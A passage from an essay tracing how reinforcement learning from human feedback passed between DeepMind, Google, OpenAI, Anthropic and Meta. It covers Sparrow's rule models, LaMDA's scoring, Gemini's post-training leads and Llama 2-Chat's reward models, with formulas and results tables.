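Here $L_{\text{A2C}}$ is the algorithm's usual loss, $D_{KL}$ measures the drift from the starting model, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. OpenAI's researchers had instead subtracted the drift penalty from the reward. The improved model then wrote new answers for contractors to rate, and the team ran the whole cycle six times.

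Contractors judged whether each answer was plausible and supported by its evidence. The researchers tested the models with a single answer per question, and also with the reward model choosing the best of 16 or 64:

| Model | Short factual questions | Questions that need an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
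| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanations) | 75% | 67% |

Reinforcement learning added about ten points when the model gave only one answer. But the headline figure of 80% came from a model trained without reinforcement learning, which used the reward model to choose among its answers. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, so there was less to gain from choosing among them. The reinforcement learning had also focused on questions that need explanations, which may be why it helped more with those.

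An answer can be supported by a quote and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters accepted this answer as plausible and supported.

### How Sparrow works

Sparrow extended GopherCite's approach from single questions to conversations. It started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and a handwritten prompt that showed how a good conversation goes. Eight of GopherCite's 11 authors worked on Sparrow.

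Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. In one task, contractors read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies. In the other, they received one rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and reported whether it had.

DeepMind trained a separate reward model on data from each kind of work. The preference model scores a reply by predicting how much people will like it. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule.

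Writing separate rules takes more work than asking people to look out for harm in general, so the researchers tested whether the extra work improved the results. Raters agreed with each other more often about specific rules than about a general ban on harmful statements. The researchers then trained two classifiers on the same few hundred conversations. The classifier given the rules scored 0.85, and the one trained only on "safe" or "unsafe" labels scored 0.77, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

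When it answers, Sparrow writes eight replies, four of them based on search results, and shows the one with the highest combined score:

$$R = \frac{e^{p}}{e^{p} + e^{\bar p}} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i \right)^{1/n}$$

where $p$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar p$ the average preference score, and $q_i$ the estimated probability that the reply obeys rule $i$. Suppose that there are only two rules. A popular reply scores 1 point above average but has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 of obeying them, so its total is 0.73 × 0.60 = 0.44. A reply of average popularity with probabilities of 0.95 for both gets 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.48, and Sparrow shows that one.

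Each rule counts for much less when there are many. With 23 rules, a reply that has a 0.4 probability of obeying one rule and is certain to obey the rest loses only 4% of its total.

The preference and rule models also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, again with A2C and a KL penalty. Sparrow trains partly on conversations with itself, in which it generates the user's lines, its own lines and the search queries, for up to 12 statements. Other training conversations begin with a person's question or attempted trick, or with a hostile question generated by Chinchilla.

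Several models of this size would not fit in memory separately, so the researchers froze the lower 64 layers of Chinchilla, shared them among all the models, and trained only the top 16 layers of each. Researchers at both labs had earlier tried and failed to make the policy and the reward model share a network, which is harder than sharing only layers that never change.

### How well it worked

Glaese and colleagues report that raters found 78% of 220 Sparrow replies both plausible and supported by the evidence Sparrow gave. All 220 replies included evidence and came on turns where raters thought the answer needed facts. The test conversations began with 200 questions or remarks, half from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and half from contractors told to ask about facts.

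A model that had only supervised fine-tuning reached 76% when it could also choose among eight replies, so reinforcement learning contributed little to this result. The figure also doesn't measure whether the replies were true. In a separate check of 100 conversations, some of the researchers looked up Sparrow's claims themselves and found about 80% true or mostly true. They also note that it is not hard to find questions Sparrow gets wrong.

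In the other main result, contractors who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. They tested 18 of the 23 rules, and each contractor judged whether their own attempt had worked. Verdicts of "unsure" did not count.

Sparrow did not improve on the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, insults and microaggressions (small slights against a group). Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the contractors from upsetting material. For medical questions and stereotypes, Sparrow could also find web pages that seemed to support a bad answer. Many of the people who picked the best replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have chosen replies that broke them.

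Reinforcement learning may have contributed more to rule-following than to the evidence score. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies more but led to more broken rules. Adding the rule model and hostile practice conversations reversed much of that increase. However, on ambiguous questions about people from different groups, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means an even balance and 1 means choosing the stereotype every time.

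### Who designed the training

Sparrow's contribution list doesn't credit Irving with building the reinforcement learning scheme or the reward models, which seems at first to count against his importance. Six people designed and built the reinforcement learning scheme: Nat McAleese, Amelia Glaese, Vlad Firoiu, Maribeth Rauh, John Aslanides and Po-Sen Huang. Irving supervised the project with McAleese and Lisa Anne Hendricks, worked on web search, evaluations, and the operations and ethics of data collection, and helped write the paper.

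In GopherCite's list, however, Irving is one of five people who designed and developed the training scheme, along with McAleese, Jacob Menick, Maja Trebacz and Vladimir Mikulik. He also made the first prototype of the constraint that keeps quotations exact, and he and McAleese supervised the work. All four of Sparrow's lead authors had worked on GopherCite, so they had already done one RLHF project with Irving and needed less of his help with Sparrow's design.

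The technical choices, on the other hand, look little like a copy of OpenAI's system:

| Part of the system | OpenAI's language work | DeepMind's language work | Where DeepMind could have found it without Irving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Learns from comparisons | Learns from comparisons and from judgements of evidence or rules | The comparisons, in the joint 2017 paper |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO | A2C | The joint 2017 paper |
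| KL penalty | Deducted from the reward | Part of the training loss in GopherCite | The general idea, in papers by Jaques and by Ziegler |
| Examples for supervised fine-tuning | Written by people | Written by the model and approved by raters | Its own solution |
| Choice of raters | By agreement with researchers, from 2020 | The same in GopherCite | OpenAI's 2020 paper |
| Fresh comparisons | Collected in batches | Collected in repeated rounds | OpenAI's 2020 paper |

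Sparrow's use of A2C is better evidence about DeepMind's engineers than about where the project came from. Irving joined a lab with its own reinforcement learning specialists and software, and he had good reason to use what they already had, although someone who had brought over OpenAI's whole system would probably have used PPO.

The most suggestive sign of Irving's influence is how DeepMind chose its raters. In OpenAI's 2019 project, which Irving led, contractors often disagreed with the researchers. GopherCite's team tested contractors first and used only those who agreed with its own preferences at least 85% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, several of whom had also come from OpenAI, made no such check. But OpenAI had described similar screening in 2020, and Irving is not among the people who led GopherCite's quality control.

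In the GopherCite paper, Menick and colleagues tested using the first sentence of a Wikipedia article as evidence for a correct answer, and cited the 2019 project, where copying opening sentences had done surprisingly well. Raters accepted the Wikipedia sentences as evidence only 19% of the time. Irving would have remembered the surprising 2019 result, but anyone could have read about it.

Much of what DeepMind used had already been published. Glaese and colleagues say they follow Stiennon and colleagues in repeatedly collecting new judgements and using them to improve the model. They adopt Anthropic's division of good behaviour into "helpful, honest, and harmless", but replace "honest" with "correct" because their methods don't address honesty directly. Deep Ganguli, who co-wrote both of Anthropic's papers, commented on a draft of their paper.

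Even Anthropic's division has a personal link to Irving. Amanda Askell, who developed it, had co-written an article with him arguing that AI safety needs social scientists. After joining DeepMind, Irving mentioned the article in an online comment and said he was now working with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology. The Sparrow paper cites the article twice, and some of the paper's researchers worked on ethics and wrote the rules in consultation with legal and other experts.

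### What a contribution list leaves out

Irving's influence is easier to see in Sparrow's purpose, which is where a supervisor can influence a project most. According to Christiano, Irving already wanted to go beyond RLHF to debates between AI systems when he joined OpenAI in 2017. Five years later, Glaese and colleagues wrote that they had chosen dialogue partly to prepare for using it to supervise AI systems, and described debate as the adversarial version of this kind of supervision.

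They illustrate the point with their own discussion of one of Sparrow's replies. One author misjudged the reply, and a second corrected the mistake but missed a flaw that another author then noticed. If the people who wrote the rules need several rounds to judge one reply, a contractor working alone will often get it wrong. Menick and colleagues likewise present quotations as one step towards answers that people can check, and suggest debate as a way to catch quotations taken out of context.

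DeepMind did not need Irving to become interested in such help for human judges. Recursive reward modelling had the same purpose, and Leike and colleagues described debate in 2018 as a promising alternative that needed more evidence. But they thanked Irving and Christiano for detailed comments, so OpenAI's researchers had some influence on DeepMind's plan.

People also pass on experience in conversation, which a contribution list would not show. Irving wrote in another comment that he began to think about AI safety in detail only when he started working with others, and that he had hardly formed his own views before he had spent months talking to "Paul", presumably Christiano. Irving's new colleagues could have learned from talking to him which experiments were likely to fail.

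The timing fits both explanations. GopherCite appeared roughly two years after Irving's move, long enough for him to build a team. But the project needed a strong language model whoever led it, and DeepMind first described Gopher in 2021.

DeepMind could almost certainly have worked out the training method without Irving, but it is less clear that it would have built a system like Sparrow by 2022. Leike was the obvious person to lead such a project because he had co-written all of DeepMind's main papers on human feedback. But he left for OpenAI, where he co-led InstructGPT within about a year of taking over. Of the people who had co-written those earlier DeepMind papers, only Irving also co-wrote the GopherCite and Sparrow papers.

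## How Google moved from LaMDA to Gemini

In January 2022 Google presented LaMDA, a family of conversational language models that it had trained without RLHF. Later that year DeepMind, which had the same parent company, presented two systems trained with RLHF. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. By December 2023 Google was using RLHF on Gemini, its new flagship model.

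Google Brain had connections to reinforcement learning from human feedback well before LaMDA. Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, worked at Google Brain for a time. In 2019 the lab hired Natasha Jaques, whose KL penalty OpenAI had adopted. Neither co-wrote the LaMDA paper.

### How LaMDA used human judgements

OpenAI's contractors chose between texts, while Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, asked crowdworkers to judge one reply at a time. In 6,400 conversations, five people marked whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting, and a reply passed if at least three said yes. Sensibleness alone would have favoured dull replies, since a simple program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it. In another 8,000 conversations, three people checked each reply against a list of safety objectives.

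The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these labels, so the network that wrote the replies could also score them. During a conversation it writes several candidates and drops any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. The user sees the remaining candidate with the highest value of

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose a clear, detailed reply has probabilities of 0.85 for sensibleness, 0.80 for specificity and 0.40 for interestingness, and a witty but confusing one has 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90. With equal weights, the witty reply would win 2.30 to 2.05. The triple weight on sensibleness puts the clear reply ahead, 3.75 to 3.30.

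The researchers also used the predictions to select training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of conversation from LaMDA's pretraining data, kept 800,000 that looked safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and used those for supervised fine-tuning.

LaMDA learned to check facts by imitating crowdworkers, who looked up the claims in its replies and rewrote the replies to match what they found. In one conversation, its draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró. Miró was active until the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibition came later. After two searches, LaMDA replaced the claim with a sourced remark about her background in Japanese flower arrangement. With this training, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims.

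LaMDA's scoring step does much the same job as a reward model, and picking the top candidate resembles the best-of-$N$ method that OpenAI tested in 2020. But nobody compared replies with each other, and no reinforcement learning algorithm trained LaMDA to score well, so its method is not RLHF in the narrow sense. Glaese and colleagues drew the same distinction when they compared LaMDA with Sparrow. The drawback of LaMDA's approach is that it must repeat the selection for every reply and can only choose among replies the model already tends to write.

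### Why Google did without RLHF in 2022

Timing partly explains why LaMDA's researchers did not build on reinforcement learning from human preferences. The LaMDA paper appeared two months before the InstructGPT and GopherCite papers. But OpenAI's paper on summaries had been public for more than a year, and LaMDA's researchers were following OpenAI's work. They discuss GPT-3 and WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, and describe WebGPT as learning to imitate people. Their review of earlier research does not discuss reinforcement learning from human preferences, though they may have read about it.

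The results gave Thoppilan and colleagues little reason to try a more complicated method. They found that the fine-tuned LaMDA models came close to crowdworkers on several measures and beat them on interestingness, although they warn that the crowdworkers had little training or incentive to write well. The models remained well below the human level on safety and factual support.

Google also had no chatbot to release. Quartz (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of LaMDA's authors, had pushed for one inside the company. They left in 2021 after Google decided not to pursue the idea aggressively, and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. A lab about to release a chatbot to millions of people has a stronger reason to add another stage of training than a lab that wants to publish research, which can stop once its model does well on the lab's own measures. This fits the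 view that labs adopt RLHF once their products need it, although nobody at Google has given this as the reason.

Some knowledge passed between LaMDA's researchers and DeepMind, but the documented part went from Google to DeepMind. Glaese and colleagues write that Sparrow's rules resemble LaMDA's safety objectives, and they cite the LaMDA paper as they would any other lab's. They reworked the objectives into short rules that a contractor could understand without further context.

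### Bard and PaLM 2

Business Insider reported that ChatGPT's popularity led Google's management to declare a "code red" in December 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in *An important next step on our AI journey*, and said that it would start with a lightweight version of LaMDA. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 (Hsiao and Collins, 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*).

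Google said it would combine external feedback with its own testing to make Bard's answers better, safer and more factual. This does not establish that Google used RLHF, because feedback can mean complaints and suggestions as well as preference comparisons, and LaMDA's method also used human judgements without being RLHF.

Bard later ran on PaLM 2, a language model that Google released in May 2023. Casper and colleagues named Bard as an example of RLHF in their survey that year, so Google may have adopted the method for Bard some time between Bard's launch and the survey. The survey describes Bard from outside Google, however, and Google's own account of the change is brief. The technical report *Gemini* (2023) compares Gemini with a version of Bard that ran on PaLM 2 and had "an older post-training recipe", but does not describe that recipe alongside the comparison.

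Raters preferred Gemini Pro to that version of Bard in all five languages tested. Average scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale from −1.5 (strongest preference for Bard) to 1.5 (strongest preference for Gemini). Google had changed both the underlying model and the post-training, so these scores do not show how much the change in post-training contributed.

### What Google disclosed about Gemini

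Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind in April 2023. That December, Google finally described a complete RLHF pipeline in the first Gemini report, with the same three stages as InstructGPT. The prompts came from contractors, licensed sources and synthetic data. Human experts wrote some of the answers for supervised fine-tuning, and a model generated others, which people sometimes revised. For the reward model, people compared candidate answers or rated single ones.

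The researchers kept collecting new judgements and improving the reward model during reinforcement learning. They found that the value of human feedback depended heavily on which prompts they chose and how they generated the candidate responses.

In a test that isolates the contribution of RLHF, raters compared two Gemini Pro models on questions about images. They preferred the model trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to the one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, by 0.22 on the same scale from −1.5 to 1.5. This margin is larger than Gemini Pro's over the older Bard in any of the five languages, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

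Google's description gives the order of the stages but not enough detail for an outsider to reproduce them. It omits the number of comparisons, the size of the reward model, any measure of how well raters agreed, and the name of the reinforcement learning algorithm. It also does not mention a KL penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic had published all of these details for their 2022 systems, though Anthropic's researchers measured rater agreement only roughly.

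*Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the clearest indication of how Google trained Gemini 1.5, released in 2024. It reports that Google had improved supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning since announcing 1.5, which implies that 1.5 went through the same three stages. It does not show what judgements or algorithm Google used for 1.5.

### Who led Gemini's post-training

If Gemini's pipeline came from Sparrow, Sparrow's researchers should have had important roles in it. Going by names, at least 20 of Sparrow's 34 authors appear among Gemini's contributors. That overlap looks impressive until one sees the length of the list, which runs to many hundreds of people from across Google. The leadership roles are more informative:

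| Role in Gemini | People | Authors of the LaMDA or Sparrow paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall lead for post-training | Slav Petrov | Neither |
| Co-lead for fine-tuning | David Silver | Neither |
| Co-leads for reinforcement learning techniques | Ioannis Antonoglou, Julian Schrittwieser | Neither |
| Lead for human data | Amelia Glaese | Sparrow |
| Co-leads for research on the Gemini app | Cosmo Du, Ed Chi, Heng-Tze Cheng | Chi and Cheng: LaMDA |
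| Co-leads for fine-tuning the app's models | Hanzhao Lin, YaGuang Li, Yong Cheng | Li: LaMDA |

Glaese's role is the strongest link between Sparrow and Gemini. She was first author of the Sparrow paper and one of the six people who designed Sparrow's reinforcement learning scheme. At Gemini she was in charge of human data, the area that published papers had explained least. Three others of the six, Vlad Firoiu, Maribeth Rauh and John Aslanides, also worked on Gemini but did not lead a team. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who were also authors on the Sparrow paper, ran the whole Gemini programme, but as DeepMind executives they would probably have done so whatever method it used.

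Geoffrey Irving is listed as a contributor, the category for people who were partially involved. He may have influenced Gemini through colleagues he had worked with on GopherCite and Sparrow, but he did not direct its post-training.

In Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, Laskin, who worked on Gemini, says that he led the training of the reward model and that Antonoglou led the RLHF effort. The two had since founded a company together, so Laskin had a reason to emphasize their roles, but Google's list confirms Antonoglou's leading position.

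Antonoglou came from a different branch of DeepMind. He had helped build the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He also co-led MuZero's development, according to Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. Silver and Schrittwieser are known for the same line of work on games. The group had deep experience of reinforcement learning, but it had not needed a reward model trained on human opinion because the rules of the games supplied the reward.

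Laskin's recollections suggest that such people could learn the rest. He says that post-training methods had become fairly stable and that the main difficulty was data. In his account, the team made a model good at conversation by collecting data about conversation, and could have taught it other skills the same way. He adds, however, that chat needs different algorithms from tasks with a clear right answer, because its quality is subjective.

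### Google's own alternative

Google's researchers were also developing a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues published it in *SLiC-HF* in May 2023, a month after the merger. Five of the six authors list their affiliation as Google DeepMind and one as Google Research, and none had worked on Sparrow. They probably began before the merger, since a month is very little time for such a project.

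SLiC-HF starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt $x$ it takes a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, and minimises

$$L(\theta) = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first part of the loss trains the model to make the better answer more probable than the worse one by a margin $\delta$. Suppose the margin is 1 and the log-probabilities are −42 for the better answer and −41.5 for the worse one. This part of the loss is then 1 + 42 − 41.5 = 1.5. If training changes the log-probabilities to −41 and −42.5, the better answer leads by more than the margin, so this part falls to zero and the pair no longer pushes the model.

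The second part, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the model for still giving a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that this keeps the model from straying from its supervised starting point. It therefore serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF. Developers can take the better and worse answers directly from human comparisons, or have a separate reward model sort the answers into pairs.

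Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summarising Reddit posts, the task for which OpenAI had released its comparisons in 2020. They report that it clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning and was competitive with earlier PPO systems, while it was simpler to build, easier to tune and took less compute to run. It also worked with human judgements of a different model's answers, so a lab could reuse old comparisons instead of paying for new ones.

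Five of SLiC-HF's six authors are listed among Gemini's contributors, so the Gemini team had access to people who knew the method. But Google describes a reinforcement learning stage for Gemini, and SLiC-HF was designed to avoid one. The team could have used both, though nothing in its description of post-training suggests that it used SLiC-HF. The paper is therefore weak evidence of how Google trained Gemini, but it does show that a group at Google had learned to train on human preferences using a task and ideas that were already public, apparently without help from anyone on Sparrow.

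### What came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers

The *Gemini* report cites the InstructGPT paper for the supervised stage and Anthropic's 2022 paper for RLHF. It does not cite Sparrow in its general description of post-training or in the part on safety training.

Read on their own, these citations would suggest that Google learned RLHF entirely from its competitors, even though Sparrow's first author was leading the collection of human data. They may simply point readers to the best-known papers. The features of the pipeline are a better guide:

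| What Google describes for Gemini | LaMDA | Sparrow | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compare answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| People also judge single answers | Yes | Yes, on rules and evidence | Not for their main reward models |
| Safety judgements join the general reward-model data | No, a safety filter | No, a separate rule model | Yes, at Anthropic |
| A model revises answers to fit a written policy | No | No | Yes, in *Constitutional AI* |

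The description of Gemini does not include Sparrow's most original feature, a model that checks each rule separately. Google's researchers listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and unfounded medical advice, but they used the list to write difficult prompts. They then mixed people's safety preferences into the general reward-model data, which is closer to Anthropic's approach.

For some of its safety examples, Google had a model revise its own answers and choose between candidates according to versions of Google's existing content policy. Google's researchers describe this method as loosely inspired by *Constitutional AI*, in which Anthropic had a model revise its answers to follow a list of written principles. The documented route from Anthropic to Google in this case is published research.

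The rest of Gemini's feedback method is harder to trace to a single lab, because by 2023 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used preference comparisons, a reward model and repeated rounds of feedback. Google did not publish the detailed settings that might have shown which lab's version it followed.

### Researchers who left for OpenAI

While Google was deciding what to do about chatbots, OpenAI hired at least five Google AI employees in the months before ChatGPT's release, according to The Information. One unnamed person told the publication that they were instrumental in getting ChatGPT ready. Business Insider identified the five as Barret Zoph, Liam Fedus, Luke Metz, Jacob Menick and Rapha Gontijo Lopes, and noted that OpenAI thanked all of them in its ChatGPT announcement. The acknowledgement confirms that they contributed but not what each did.

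Menick is the most interesting of the five because he was first author on GopherCite at DeepMind, so he had already trained a language model with RLHF before he joined OpenAI. But neither he nor the others can have brought the basic method, since OpenAI had published InstructGPT in March 2022. They could have brought experience of what fails, or they could just have been extra skilled staff when the company was short of time.

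More people left Google for OpenAI after the release. The Information counted at least four more from Google Brain, and Business Insider quotes Hyung Won Chung's announcement that he had joined OpenAI after three years at Google Brain. ForkLog's *OpenAI hired former Google employees to build ChatGPT* also names Jacob Devlin, best known for the language model BERT.

Some of them came back to Google. The Gemini report lists Devlin as a core contributor and Shane Gu as a contributor. Gu is probably the Shixiang Gu who co-wrote the papers behind the KL penalty and later joined the ChatGPT team. Either could have told the Gemini team how OpenAI worked, within the limits of what they were allowed to share. But the list comes from a version of the report that Google revised after renaming Bard as Gemini in 2024, so they may have arrived too late to affect the first models.

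The Decoder's *Key OpenAI employees join Google* repeats a claim by the German broadcaster BR24, based on interviews with current and former employees, that more OpenAI staff were leaving for Google. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that any of them worked on post-training.

### What a merger can carry

Google and DeepMind had the same owner, but that had done little to spread RLHF. For years Google could have asked DeepMind's researchers about a method they had helped to invent, and may have done so, but LaMDA's training shows no sign of it. Google Brain and DeepMind had separate projects and leaders, and researchers at one had no particular reason to adopt the other's methods.

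After the merger, Glaese and her colleagues could in principle bring Sparrow's code, data and contractors to Gemini, and keep working together. A researcher who changes companies has to leave those resources behind and start again from memory, and reading the Sparrow paper would not have provided them either. There is no public evidence of how much of Sparrow's software or data Gemini reused.

A merger is also less selective than hiring. A lab that wants RLHF can look for someone who has done it, as OpenAI could when it recruited Menick. Google instead gained all of DeepMind, and the people who came to lead Gemini's reinforcement learning were experts on games, not the designers of Sparrow. They had a general skill that happened to fit, and they could learn RLHF itself from colleagues or papers.

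Pressure to release a product mattered at least as much. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* (thetranscriptdesk), Kavukcuoglu says that frontier research cannot advance without going into products. Google had not put LaMDA's chatbot into a product in 2021. After ChatGPT changed Google's priorities, the company had InstructGPT to copy, SLiC-HF in development and Sparrow's team in the same group of companies. It would very probably have begun training on human preferences even without the merger. More plausibly, the merger decided who did the work and made reinforcement learning the natural choice over a simpler substitute.

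## Whether Meta and later labs could build it from published work

Google could draw on DeepMind, which had worked with human feedback for years. Meta had no such partner when it trained Llama 2-Chat, the chatbot version of a language model it released in July 2023. Llama 2-Chat is therefore the best available test of whether a lab could learn RLHF from publications. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes the training in detail. None of the paper's 68 authors had co-written the main RLHF papers from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind.

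Author lists can omit advisers, but Thomas Scialom, who led the post-training, has also described in two interviews how his team learned the method.

### What Meta had tried before

Meta's researchers knew about RLHF before ChatGPT came out but had chosen a different approach. In August 2022 they released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with up to 175 billion parameters, on a public website for US adults. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that a chatbot should learn from the public because paid crowdworkers may not want what ordinary users want. They cited InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant as systems whose developers had people rank replies.

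*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) studied how best to use feedback. Crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway, and marked whether each reply was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they explained why and supplied a better search query, a relevant passage from the search results or a better reply. The researchers collected and released more than 14,000 conversations.

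They then trained a reward model on the satisfactory and unsatisfactory replies. They used it to pick the best of several candidate replies during a conversation and, separately, to fine-tune the chatbot on the highest-ranked candidates. Both methods did worse than DIRECTOR, in which a second output layer estimates, word by word, whether the reply is turning out well and steers the chatbot accordingly.

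None of this was RLHF in the narrow sense, because people did not compare replies and no reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy. But Meta used almost exactly the same method, fine-tuning on the highest-ranked replies, for Llama 2 a year later. Its 2022 results had counted against the method, perhaps because the reward model was tiny, with 311 million parameters, and learned only from good-or-bad labels.

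Few of the same people worked on Llama 2 either. Four of BlenderBot 3's 18 authors did, but none of the six who had compared the feedback methods. Jason Weston, the last author on both 2022 papers, commented on a draft of the Llama 2 paper.

### A team that started from papers

Llama 2's post-training had more to do with Galactica, a Meta language model for science. Eight of Galactica's nine authors also worked on Llama 2, including Scialom and Ross Taylor. Taylor had co-founded Papers with Code, a website for researchers that Meta bought, according to Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*.

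Meta released Galactica, which was trained without RLHF, two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it within days after heavy criticism. Scialom told the podcast Latent Space that Meta first set out to collect labels for RLHF for a follow-up called Galactica Instruct, which Meta never released. He said that after ChatGPT came out, Meta's leaders wanted a competitor as soon as possible.

Scialom had come close to the method years before he led post-training at Meta, as a doctoral student at the Sorbonne studying text generation with reinforcement learning. He said that OpenAI's early RLHF work had inspired his papers, but that academics could not afford to pay people for continuous labelling. He used a network in place of the human judge.

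He was still not convinced by RLHF when work on Llama 2 began. In Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 713* (2023), he said he knew OpenAI and Anthropic relied on it, but that he and most researchers around him considered human-written answers the gold standard. He expected human comparisons of model answers to be a cheaper substitute. Touvron and colleagues recall that reinforcement learning seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers.

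Scialom changed his mind a few weeks into the project, when he found that the model's answers were usually better than the ones annotators had written. The paper reports only that, in a check of 180 examples, the model's answers were often competitive with the human ones. Meta stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 and spent more on comparisons.

According to Scialom, a model trained to imitate people also learns their mistakes. Someone who cannot write a good haiku can still pick the better of two, so comparisons can teach a model to write better than its annotators. Leike and colleagues had based DeepMind's 2018 plan on a similar assumption.

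According to Scialom, the existing papers gave his team "some intuition" but not the details of training at large scale. He did not know whether Meta needed 100,000, one million or ten million labels, how often to retrain the models, or which algorithm to use, and said the team "had to reinvent the wheel". The literature was slightly more helpful than this suggests, since Ouyang et al. and Bai et al. had published their algorithms and dataset sizes. But they had not shown how much a lab would gain from ten times as many comparisons, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what ChatGPT had needed.

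### How Meta trained Llama 2-Chat

Annotators wrote a prompt, received replies from two versions of the model, and picked the better one. They also marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Some judged helpfulness, while others judged safety and tried to provoke unsafe replies.

Meta collected new comparisons every week, using replies from its latest models where possible, much as Anthropic had done. The 14 batches contained 1,418,091 comparisons in total, more than eight times as many as Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356. As the models improved, annotators found it harder to choose between replies, and a growing share of their judgements fell into the weakest category of preference.

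Latent Space's *Llama 2* put the cost of this annotation at about $20 million. If that is right, each comparison cost about $14, nearly 2,000 times the cost per label implied by the 2017 paper's estimate of $36 for 5,000 labels. Meta's annotators also wrote their own prompts and held conversations that averaged about four turns, whereas those in 2017 spent a few seconds on each pair of video clips.

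#### Two reward models and a margin

Bai and colleagues had found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Both started as copies of the chat model, because a reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might fail to detect invented facts and give them high scores.

Meta also changed the loss function to use the annotators' four grades:

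$$\text{loss}(r) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

This is InstructGPT's loss for a single pair of replies, with an added margin $m$ that grows with the strength of the preference. If the chosen reply scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, the same as for two replies with equal scores and no margin, so training pushes the scores further apart.

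Touvron and colleagues tested a small and a large set of margins on the helpfulness model. The accuracy figures show how often the reward model agreed with the annotator:

| Margin, from weakest to strongest preference | Accuracy on "significantly better" | Accuracy on "negligibly better" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 0 to 1 | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 0 to 3 | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

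The margin is Meta's most visible change to the published formula, but it raised overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. It also pushed the scores towards extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such shifts. Many of the pairs were close, which helps explain why overall accuracy was only 63%, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers argue that accuracy on the clear-cut pairs matters most for improving the chatbot.

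For reinforcement learning, Meta had to combine the two scores into one reward. It used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or if the reply's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On an ordinary prompt, a reply scoring 0.10 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness therefore got 0.10, while one scoring 0.40 for safety and 0.70 for helpfulness got 0.70. In Sparrow's formula, by contrast, a reply's popularity could partly make up for breaking a rule. In tests, 89% of the replies below Meta's threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe replies fell below it.

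#### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions. Until the fourth, it relied on a technique it called rejection sampling. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta used supervised fine-tuning to train the chat model on that answer. Meta did this selection during training, rather than at the time of use as in OpenAI's best-of-$N$ method and Google's LaMDA, so the finished model needed to write only one answer. Meta also trained the smaller Llama models on the large model's best answers.

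The third version had learned only from the second version's answers, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta's researchers then added the best answers from all earlier versions. They say this fixed the problem but give no figures.

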